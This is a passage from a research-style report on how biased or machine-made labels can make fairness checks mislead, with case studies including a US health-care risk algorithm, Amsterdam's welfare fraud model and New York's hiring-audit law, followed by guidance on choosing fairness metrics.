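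*False Confidence* uses neck scans from 1,231 patients at Duke University, about 40% of which have expert outlines. The audited model was trained on 318 expert and 480 machine-made outlines. A second model, trained only on expert outlines, produced the machine-made outlines for the 76 test scans.

| | Breast scans, expert labels | Breast scans, machine labels | Neck scans, expert labels | Neck scans, machine labels |
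|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 74% | 72% | 90% | 97% |
| Gap between age groups | 4.0 points | 5.6 points | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| p-value for age | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.026 |

The gap is the difference in averages for the breast scans and in medians for the neck scans. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as statistically significant.

The machine-made labels changed the conclusion only in the neck scans. None of the 63 tests by age, sex and race was significant when the experts' labels were used. With the machine's labels, 11 were significant, all of them for age. The spread of scores within an age group had fallen from 5.8 points to 1.4, so even a tiny difference could reach significance. An auditor who looked only at significance would have reported a gap of 0.6 points as a problem.

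The two distortions differ because of where the labels came from. A separate model outlined the breast tumours and did worse on younger patients, whereas the two neck models shared training labels and so made similar mistakes. *False Confidence* recommends stating who or what made the reference labels and reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance. It also counts scores as a warning sign when they are much higher and vary much less against machine labels than against experts' labels.

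The breast study also examined where the gap came from. When the researchers trained a model on the machine-made labels, the true gap widened from 4.0 to 6.6 points. When they gave each age group the same number of easy and hard cases, the gap was still 3.6 points. Younger patients' tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, and the researchers conclude that these cases are harder to learn. They also report that replacing the best labels with machine-made ones had no meaningful effect. This conclusion seems too strong, because the gap stayed at 4.2 points when they replaced the labels of younger patients but rose to 5.7 when they replaced those of older patients.

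Expert labels are a better reference in both studies, but they may still be wrong. Dense breast tissue is more common in younger women and can hide the edge of a tumour from a radiologist as well as from a model. The neck study has only 76 scans with expert labels, about 20 of them from Black patients, so it could easily have missed a racial gap.

### Evidence from outside the file

An employer can often get better labels for a random sample at a modest cost. In the example where assessors marked 200 of group B's 500 qualified applicants as unqualified, the file lists 700 people in the group as unqualified. If new assessors re-examined 100 of them at random, they would find about 29 who were qualified, with a margin of error of about 9 either way. The employer would then know that the labels were biased and roughly how badly.

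The sample would also help determine whether the model had learned the assessors' mistakes, which is a harder problem. The model would have accepted about 23 of those 29 people if the mistakes were random, but none if it had learned to reject foreign diplomas. A hundred re-examinations would almost certainly be enough to distinguish these cases.

Rare errors are harder to catch. If only 1% of the 700 labels were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors more than a third of the time. A random audit also misses any prejudice that the new assessors share with the old ones, and it covers only people in the file. Some outcomes are expensive or impossible to check afterwards, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

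Sometimes a physical measurement can replace a second opinion, as the blood tests in UK Biobank did for missed diagnoses. *Fairness Testing* describes research that used the movements of facial muscles to check labels for emotions in photographs. In many datasets, men's and women's expressions were labelled differently, especially for happiness and anger. Such measurements exist for only some outcomes, and not for whether a job applicant is qualified.

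Surveys and population statistics are useful when an organisation cannot re-examine individuals. The surveys of drug use and crime victims mentioned in the previous section indicate roughly how many offences never lead to an arrest. Legast and colleagues cite work that compares training data with demographic reference data, which can reveal that a group is missing. Because this evidence describes groups, an auditor can use it to estimate how many labels are wrong but not which ones. Survey answers can also be untrue, and if people in one group are less willing to admit to an offence, the survey has its own label bias.

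Researchers can study real prejudice by collecting both fair and biased labels for the same people. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, took existing records of students' lives, study habits and exam results and asked people to predict the students' grades from limited information, expecting stereotypes of boys as lazy to influence the predictions. The exam result is the fair label and the prediction is the biased one. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which uses the dataset, reports that it covers 856 students and that the researchers had primed the participants to be biased against boys.

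This dataset has an advantage over planted bias because people made the mistakes in its labels. Lenders and Calders argue in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* that simulated labels are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. *ABCFair* found on this dataset that methods that looked best on biased labels did worse on unbiased ones, and *ProbLog4Fairness* reports a similar result. Legast and colleagues report that Lenders and Calders had seen the same with some methods in their own first experiments.

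Such datasets are scarce because they need an outcome that everyone had a chance to achieve. Every student in this one sat the exam, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets to show how well they would have done the job. Lenders and Calders assume that the exam is fair, which may not hold if boys had been taught worse or marked more harshly. The participants were also not teachers deciding anyone's future, and the priming may have made them more biased.

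A dataset with two labels can show which metrics and repairs work under one real prejudice, but not whether an employer's own assessors share it. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, argues that auditors should look for the parts of the data where a system discriminates instead of relying on a single fairness score. The employer would then re-examine some applicants with foreign diplomas and some without, and compare how often the original assessors were wrong in each group.

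## Have systems in use passed a fairness check while being biased?

Yes, but very few cases are well documented. The clearest is a US health-care algorithm. Its scores matched patients' later costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A welfare model in Amsterdam met the city's fairness standard in testing and then failed it in live use. COMPAS is a less clear case because nobody knows how many offences are missing from the arrest records.

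### The health-care algorithm

US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, they apply these algorithms to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital.

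The algorithm scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their costs, diagnoses and test results, so they could check calibration across races against both cost and health.

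Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm passed a fairness check that used cost as the outcome. It failed when the outcome was health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients.

The averages for the whole sample help explain the two results:

| | White patients | Black patients |
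|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Yearly cost | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits per year | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits per year | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Share of the patients studied | 88% | 12% |
| Share of the programme | 81.8% | 18.2% |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions, but their care cost only 12% more. In an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus point out that less is spent on people who cannot get treatment. A model trained to predict cost will therefore underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting care.

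The calibration check missed the problem because it used the wrong label, and demographic parity would have missed it too. The last two rows of the table imply that Black patients entered the programme at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients, so an auditor comparing only these rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. But Black patients were sicker on average and more of them needed the help, a real difference in base rates that demographic parity would have ignored.

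To measure the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping patients at the programme's cut-off. They replaced a white patient just above it with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the two were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure shows how large the disparity was, but it is not a forecast of the share under a better algorithm.

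Obermeyer and colleagues separately trained new models on different labels to look for a better algorithm. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer also repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same bias. With a trial version that predicted both health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% smaller. The journal's summary describes the bias as eliminated once the algorithm stops using cost as a proxy for need, which is a little stronger than the 84% reduction supports.

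This is strong evidence of a false pass. The sample was large, the scores came from a working system, and both test results and diagnoses showed that Black patients were sicker. If doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients, the real gap is even larger. The pass counts as false because the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. If the scores had been meant only to forecast spending, they would have been adequate.

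The study did not name the algorithm or its developer, and eight large insurers, two hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the results, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how many health systems have since stopped using cost as the label.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more improper applications among those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its documentation, had the city run further tests, and described the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025).

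The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then ask a flagged applicant for bank statements, call them to a meeting or visit their home. "Positive" again means the bad outcome, so a false positive is a flagged application that did not deserve investigation.

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize the "false positive share", the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the group's size. It decided against the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, because it considered that metric too focused on efficiency. The false positive share is also practical, since the city can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications. But it depends on those checks being right, and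 the city admitted that staff could interpret "worth investigating" subjectively.

Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
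| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be false positives as people with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

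The city tried to correct this by reweighing the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose applications were not. The false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

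The city reported in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, under *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It then ran a pilot that used the model to screen every incoming application. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to the register.

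In the pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed. The pilot did not achieve the fairness or efficiency the city wanted, and in November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

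### Does the training sample explain the reversal?

The training data came from past investigations, and more than half of the cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients overall. A model trained on such a sample tends to score everyone too high, which could explain why this one flagged too many people in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but considers the reversed bias harder to explain.

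A short calculation supports this distinction. For any group,

false positive share = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

where the base rate is the share of applications worth investigating. The figures for the original model imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares on the same applications, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones.

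Suppose the base rate in the pilot was 7% in both groups, and each group's false positive rate stayed the same. The false positive share would then also be about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, so the bias would have returned in its original direction. If the base rate was 7% among Dutch applicants, it would have to be above 29% among non-Dutch applicants to produce the reversal.

So an excess of suspicious cases in the training data probably does not explain the reversal by itself. The model's error rates must have changed too, unless the groups' base rates were very different. The pilot may have attracted applicants with different features, or staff may have applied different standards when they checked the flagged applications. Chance could also explain some of the change. The available results do not show which explanation is right.

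Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports had only totals that the city had calculated. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and the new results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in the city's bias report. The exact percentages are therefore less certain, but the main results agree with the city's internal reports.

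The Amsterdam pilot showed that equal false positive shares on one set of applications did not guarantee equal shares on the next. Amsterdam is a weaker example of a false pass than the health-care algorithm because the pilot did not prove that the earlier results were wrong for the applicants they covered.

### What New York makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires many employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion to publish the results of a fairness check. An employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website, and tell candidates at least 10 business days before it uses the tool, as N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144*.

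The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects candidates, the employer publishes each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool gives scores, the audit instead uses the scoring rate, the share of a group with a score above the median for everyone assessed. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

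These ratios are forms of demographic parity, so they cannot show whether a tool identifies good candidates. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 200 in each group could do it well. A tool selects 200 men, 180 of them qualified, but in effect chooses women at random, so only 80 of the 200 women it selects are qualified. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet a qualified man has a 90% chance of selection and a qualified woman 40%. A perfect ratio therefore does not show whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that this is the question under civil rights law.

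The scoring rate can also hide unequal outcomes, because employers rarely interview everyone above the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 in each group are above the median. The impact ratio is again 1, but if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

The ratios also leave out people who never reach the tool, although Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as making employers account for how their systems behave toward the actual population of job seekers. Suppose an employer advertises a job to 10,000 men and 2,000 equally suitable women, and 5% of each group apply. If the tool selects 20% of the applicants in each group, it selects 100 men and 20 women. The impact ratio is 1, even though the advertising gave far fewer women than men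 a chance to apply.

### How well the law works

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

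Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may select groups at similar rates, but employers with bad results may also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply. The published audits are therefore a poor sample of the tools in use and cannot show how common disparities are.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's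 statement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

The comptroller also found that the agency did not review the bias audits adequately, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Better enforcement would produce more published audits, but those audits would still contain the same ratios. Neither the comptroller nor the student investigators tested whether a tool with a good ratio chose candidates fairly, so their findings do not show that a biased tool passed a fairness check.

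### The four-fifths threshold in US law

The 0.8 threshold has had a larger role in federal employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can break this law without intending to discriminate. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, which disproportionately excluded Black applicants and was not significantly related to job performance. Lawyers call a claim based on this kind of requirement a "disparate impact" claim.

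A disparate impact case has three steps. The person bringing it must show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, that person can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity.

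The four-fifths rule, which applies at the first step, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted by the EEOC and three other federal bodies in 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but a court can reach a different conclusion from the statistics. The threshold is therefore a rule of thumb, and meeting it does not make an employer immune from liability.

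The guidelines require an employer to study a hiring procedure's validity, meaning whether it measures something relevant to the job, only if the procedure has an adverse impact. A tool that chose women at random, but at the same rate as men, would pass with an impact ratio of 1, so the guidelines would not require the employer to collect the evidence that could reveal the problem.

The threshold's federal standing is now weak. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. It argues that the guidelines push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid liability. Its example is New Haven, where the fire department discarded promotion exam results because white firefighters had done better. This argument is about false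 alarms, where an employer might abandon a valid test to close a statistical gap.

Under the opinion, employment practices would count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, a much easier standard for employers to meet. Its other objection is that nearly every practice has some adverse impact on some group, so the exemption from validity studies would rarely apply. This criticism is fair if any difference counts as adverse impact, but it is less convincing for employers who apply the four-fifths rule, because many differences are too small to bring the ratio of selection rates below 0.8.

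The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still face disparate impact claims, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But federal agencies have begun to act on it. The Office of Personnel Management has removed the guidelines from its rules for federal hiring, but still requires hiring practices to be job-related. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The rescission would not change how other agencies interpret and apply them, according to National Law Review.

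With less federal scrutiny, some employers may now be tempted to do fewer four-fifths calculations and validity studies. The law firm Reed Smith warns against this in *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* because the legal risk remains. If employers do cut back, fewer will abandon useful tests because of their four-fifths ratio, but they will also collect less evidence about whether their tests work, and fewer false passes will come to light.

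### Why so few cases come to light

A false pass can be detected only with better data than the original check used. Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' health records as well as the costs of their care, and Amsterdam checked its model's decisions on new applications. The medical-imaging audits described in the previous section also used better labels, but they tested research models, not systems that hospitals were using to treat patients.

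Such data are hard to get. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that companies usually keep large algorithms secret, so outside researchers may be able to document a disparity but not find its cause. They had the rare combination of the algorithm's predictions, inputs and objective, and the patients' later outcomes. Lighthouse Reports spent more than a year trying to get similar material in other investigations before Amsterdam agreed to its request.

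Many organisations never run a fairness check, so their systems cannot falsely pass one. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. An organisation whose system passes a check has little reason to pay for a second set of labels that might overturn the result. The small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that false passes are rare.

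## How should a metric be chosen when the bias is uncertain?

Most organisations have to choose a fairness metric without the second source of data that revealed the bias in the health-care algorithm. Researchers disagree about what should guide the choice. Some base it on the bias they suspect in the data, others base it on values and law, and a third group would rather focus on improving measurement.

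### Starting from the suspected bias

Favier and colleagues argue that practitioners should always consider what type of bias is in their data, because closing a gap in acceptance rates can make a model less fair when people are missing from the data. They also think people find it more natural to state how their data became biased than to pick from a list of fairness definitions.

It can still be difficult to tell which type of bias a dataset has. Favier and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. Its data relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have been more likely to report people of other nationalities than Dutch people. Favier and colleagues call this selection bias, which is correct if the dataset contains only people who were reported. But if it covers every recipient and labels unreported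 people as honest, the same tips produce label bias. Demographic parity would be reliable in that case, but it could be misleading if the dataset contains only reported people.

Correctly identifying the bias may not be enough to choose a method that corrects it. Favier and colleagues added each bias to artificial data, trained several models and tested them on fair data. One method, adversarial debiasing, trains a model so that a second model cannot predict people's group from its predictions. It did best under label bias and poorly under selection bias, as their theory implies. But reweighing, which their theory matches to selection bias, did worse on that bias than they expected. They were not sure why, but suspected that reweighing has little effect on the type of model they used. The suspected bias is therefore a better guide to which metrics and repairs to avoid than to which will work.

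### Starting from values, law and the people affected

A lender with perfect data would still have to decide whether to compare groups by approvals, refusals of good borrowers or loans that people cannot repay. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) uses the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to make this choice. Rawls requires fair equality of opportunity for positions in society, and otherwise allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

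For jobs and education, Buijsman recommends demographic parity, usually among people who are alike in relevant respects. For other decisions, he recommends the metric based on whichever error most affects the welfare of the worst-off. He argues that in lending this error is the false positive, a loan to someone who cannot repay it. In medical diagnosis, he expects it to be a missed illness.

Buijsman supports the lending example with a mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. Their fairer model cut the racial gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. It approved 12,494 Black applicants instead of 4,722, although their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820. Total lending to Black applicants rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. But the overall false positive rate rose by 362%, and Buijsman thinks the extra bad loans may have left Black applicants worse off as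 a group. He also cites simulations in which equal approval rates harmed the disadvantaged group because more of its members defaulted.

A lender can use its values to decide which error matters most, but it also needs labels that measure that error correctly. If a mortgage file records what past lenders decided instead of who repaid, some of its "false positives" are creditworthy people whom lenders wrongly refused. Such harsh labels can inflate a group's measured false positive rate, as in the example where 10% appeared to be 30%. A lender who equalized false positive rates on this data would become stricter with the people it meant to protect.

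Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge in a later chapter, *Measuring the right thing* (2025), that the earlier paper did not defend its choice of Rawls. They propose first justifying an idea of fairness for the particular setting, then deriving metrics from it. They reject simply reporting every metric, because someone must still decide whether the results are acceptable. They also doubt that one metric is usually enough. Hiring by lottery would satisfy demographic parity, for example, but most people would want an employer to consider applicants' merits.

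Sometimes the law determines part of the choice, as in New York, which requires employers to publish ratios of selection rates. The people affected may want something other than what the law requires. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. Participants chose which features to protect, which metrics to use for them and the largest gap they would accept. They considered many features that discrimination law does not cover and tailored the metrics to the context. Some preferred to design their own measure.

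Participants' limits varied but were stricter than those experts typically use, which Luo and colleagues give as a ratio of at least 0.8 or a gap of at most 10 points. The study is too small to show how common these preferences are, but it is a reason to doubt that one standard metric reflects what applicants care about. Hidden bias also matters more under stricter limits, because it takes fewer wrong labels to turn a pass into a fail.

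### Putting the effort into measurement and costs

Parity metrics can be poor targets even when the data are perfect. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and accepts everyone whose chance is at least 50%. In group A, 500 applicants have a 90% chance and 500 have a 40% chance. In group B, 200 have a 90% chance and 800 have a 40% chance.

The lender accepts 450 of the 650 people in group A who would repay, or 69%, and 180 of the 500 in group B, or 36%. It fails equal opportunity by 33 percentage points, although it applied the same standard to everyone. To close the gap by lending more to group B, it would have to make about 415 more loans to people with a 40% chance of repaying, and about 249 of them would default.

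*Cherry on the Cake* (2024) argues more generally against treating fairness as an optimization problem. It shows that the optimal solution often involves deliberate errors in one demographic group. The optimization itself can therefore lead to choosing people carelessly just to satisfy a metric, even without bad intent.

On this view, the lender should set its cut-off openly, by weighing the harm of a default against the harm of refusing a good borrower. It should then look for information that better separates good borrowers from bad among applicants with a 40% chance. The health-care case supports this approach, because changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the bias without a parity constraint.

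However, the lender's defence depends on the 40% figure being right. If its records missed some repayments in group B and the true chance was 60%, it should have accepted all 800 of those applicants. The parity gap might have been the only visible sign of the mistake. Weighing harms also requires value judgements, and better measurement takes time and money. Parity metrics are therefore more useful as warnings of possible errors than as targets.

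These approaches mostly address different problems, so an organisation can combine them. It needs a view about fairness to decide which gap matters, and it needs to know how the data arose before trusting a measurement of that gap. If several explanations fit the data, better labels will usually help more than another metric.

### What existing guides ask about the data

Several published guides turn the choice into a series of questions, but some omit whether the labels and the sample can be trusted.

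| Guide | Main basis for the choice | Asks about labels? | Asks about the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinnefeld and colleagues | Expected base rates, then how the data arose | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness Compass | Policy, base rates, labels and types of error | Yes | No |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | Characteristics of the application | Yes | Yes |
| Buijsman | Access to positions and effects on the worst-off | No | No |

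Hinnefeld and colleagues tell practitioners to start with the base rates they expect in reality. If law or ethics requires equal rates, they consider most metrics straightforward to apply. If the true rates differ, they advise considering how people entered the data and received their labels. When selection bias is suspected, they recommend normalized mutual information, which measures how much a person's group reveals about the decision. They say label bias is extremely hard to detect when base rates differ, and advise against using the ratio of acceptance rates in that case.

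This guide covers both the labels and the sample, but its advice has two weaknesses. First, equal base rates do not make every metric easy to interpret. The employer with harsh assessors had equally qualified groups, yet its model passed equal opportunity despite a real gap of 32 points. Second, normalized mutual information depends on the group sizes and the same acceptance rates as the ratio, so a real difference in base rates affects both metrics.

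*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) presents a decision tree called the Fairness Compass. Its user answers whether a policy requires equal representation, whether base rates differ, whether reliable labels exist and which errors matter most. If the labels contain human bias that the user cannot correct, the tree leads to metrics that do not use labels, such as demographic parity.

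None of the tree's main questions is about whether the sample represents the population. Ruf and Detyniecki mention faulty data collection as a reason to assume equal base rates, but that answer also leads to demographic parity, which selection bias can distort. An employer whose data omit many qualified applicants could answer every question honestly and still choose a misleading metric. Buijsman makes a similar criticism about values, arguing that a bank that wanted to help disadvantaged borrowers could follow the tree to demographic parity and end up harming them.

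The decision diagram in *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) covers more factors, including whether the sample is likely to be unrepresentative, whether the labels are reliable, and whether historical or measurement bias is likely. But a yes-or-no answer about whether the labels are reliable does not show how many of them would have to be wrong to change the result.

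Software documentation may leave the decision to the user. Amazon's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* advises customers to consult stakeholders. In one of its examples, a model recommends loans for 60 of 100 middle-aged people and 30 of 50 people of other ages, which is 60% of each group. The records show that 70 and 20 people actually received loans. A metric called difference in conditional acceptance compares the two sets of figures:

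70/60 − 20/30 = 0.5

According to the documentation, this positive value indicates potential bias against middle-aged people. The example explicitly treats the records as unbiased. If loan officers had been too harsh on the other age groups, the model could be correcting their mistakes, and the warning would be a false alarm.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting metrics

The following procedure draws on all three approaches.

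1. **Name the true outcome and the population.** An employer might want to know who could do a job after training, among everyone likely to apply. "Shortlisted by a manager" is a different outcome.
2. **Trace how the labels and the sample arose.** Makhlouf and colleagues describe an admissions system at St George's Hospital Medical School that learned from past screening decisions. Screeners had rejected applications with language mistakes, which were more common among non-native speakers, and the system learned to associate race and birthplace with rejection. The bias persisted after applicants' English improved. An accurate model is weak evidence of good labels, since it may have learned the same mistakes. Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hub*, warn that developers commonly judge data by a model's performance.
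3. **State the expected base rates and their source.** The source could be a survey, a medical study or a moral commitment to treat the groups as equal. If there is no evidence, the report should call the figure an assumption.
4. **List the plausible biases and their directions.** The list should include errors that favour the disadvantaged group, as some of the missing diagnoses in UK Biobank would have suggested.
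5. **Choose metrics that fail under different biases.** For example, an auditor could pair acceptance rates, which do not depend on the test labels, with true and false positive rates, looked at separately.
6. **Set a tolerable gap, then calculate the results and their bounds.** Setting the limit first makes it harder to choose one that the model happens to meet. Ferrara also proposes calculating the smallest gap that a test could detect in a group of a given size, since a small group may provide too little evidence for any verdict.
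7. **Get reference labels for a random sample.** People whom the model or an earlier decision-maker rejected are especially important, because their outcomes are often missing or wrong.
8. **Report the assumptions with the results.** Readers should be able to see which assumption would change the conclusion if it were false.

For step 5, testing more metrics does not necessarily provide more information. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, compared 26 metrics of models' decisions on seven datasets and found that they fell into seven clusters. They recommend deciding which types of fairness matter and testing one metric from each relevant cluster. This helps avoid repetition but does not replace step 4, because the clusters show which metrics behave alike on recorded data, and an auditor also needs to know which ones would respond differently if the records were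 wrong.

### Reading several results together

A combination of results can narrow down the explanations, though it rarely leaves only one.

| Result on the file | Possible harmless explanation | Possible hidden problem | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails demographic parity, passes equalized odds | The groups' true base rates differ | The model learned biased labels, or the check leaves out people rejected in the past | Re-examine people recorded as unqualified or never assessed |
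| Passes demographic parity, fails equalized odds | Label errors distort a fair model's error rates | The model accepts the wrong people in one group | See which error rate differs and check the labels behind it |
| Passes both | The model is fair and base rates are equal | One group's file is missing people whom the model would reject | Compare the file with all applicants |
| Fails both | Base rates differ and label errors distort the error rates | The model treats equally qualified people differently | Find the direction of any label errors before repairing the model |
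| Passes equalized odds, fails predictive parity | The groups' true base rates differ | The labels understate one group's qualifications | Estimate base rates from another source |
| Passes calibration, fails equalized odds | The groups' true base rates differ | The score accurately predicts a biased label | Test calibration against a second outcome |

A useful model can pass both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the recorded base rates are nearly equal between groups. If such a model passes both tests, but the expected base rates from step 3 differ and reliable outside evidence confirms the difference, the labels or the sample must be wrong.

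### Differences and ratios

As the four-fifths rule showed, a difference and a ratio can give conflicting verdicts on the same rates. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of false positive rates of 2% and 1%, which differ by only one point although one is twice the other. The two versions are related by

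1 − ratio = difference / larger rate

where the ratio is the smaller rate divided by the larger. Since the larger rate cannot exceed 1, a ratio close to 1 guarantees a small difference. A small difference does not guarantee a ratio close to 1.

Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They asked five research teams why their papers had used differences, and all five had simply followed earlier work.

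One weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. If a lender accepts 98% of one group and 99% of another, it rejects 2% and 1%. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.99 for acceptances but 0.5 for rejections, while the difference is one percentage point in both cases. Reporting each group's rate and size along with the ratio and the difference is therefore safer, because readers can then see whether a striking ratio comes from a handful of people.

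### A hiring example

Suppose a call centre wants a model to choose whom to interview. Last year, 1,000 people from each of two groups applied. Managers shortlisted 700 from group A and 500 from group B, and gave only those people a work test. The call centre now runs its model on all 2,000 applications.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 600 | 400 |
| Passed, and the model invites | 510 | 340 |
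| Failed the test | 100 | 100 |
| Failed, and the model invites | 20 | 20 |
| Never tested | 300 | 500 |
| Never tested, and the model invites | 30 | 40 |

The true outcome is ability to do the job, and the population is everyone who applies. The company considers the test a good measure of ability, but has results only for people whom managers shortlisted. It has no evidence that the groups differ in ability, so it assumes roughly equal base rates. The most plausible bias is that managers overlooked qualified people, perhaps more often in group B.

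The company cares most about whether qualified people get an interview, so it chooses equal opportunity and sets a limit of 5 points. It also calculates demographic parity, which Buijsman would favour for hiring and which covers the untested applicants. Among people with test results, both groups have a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 20%. The overall invitation rates are 56% and 40%, a ratio of 0.71. The first row of the previous table covers this combination.

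The bounds show that the pass on equal opportunity is fragile. If just 5% of the untested people in each group could have passed the test, the true gap could exceed the limit. If 31% could have passed, the gap would exceed the limit regardless of which of them the model invited.

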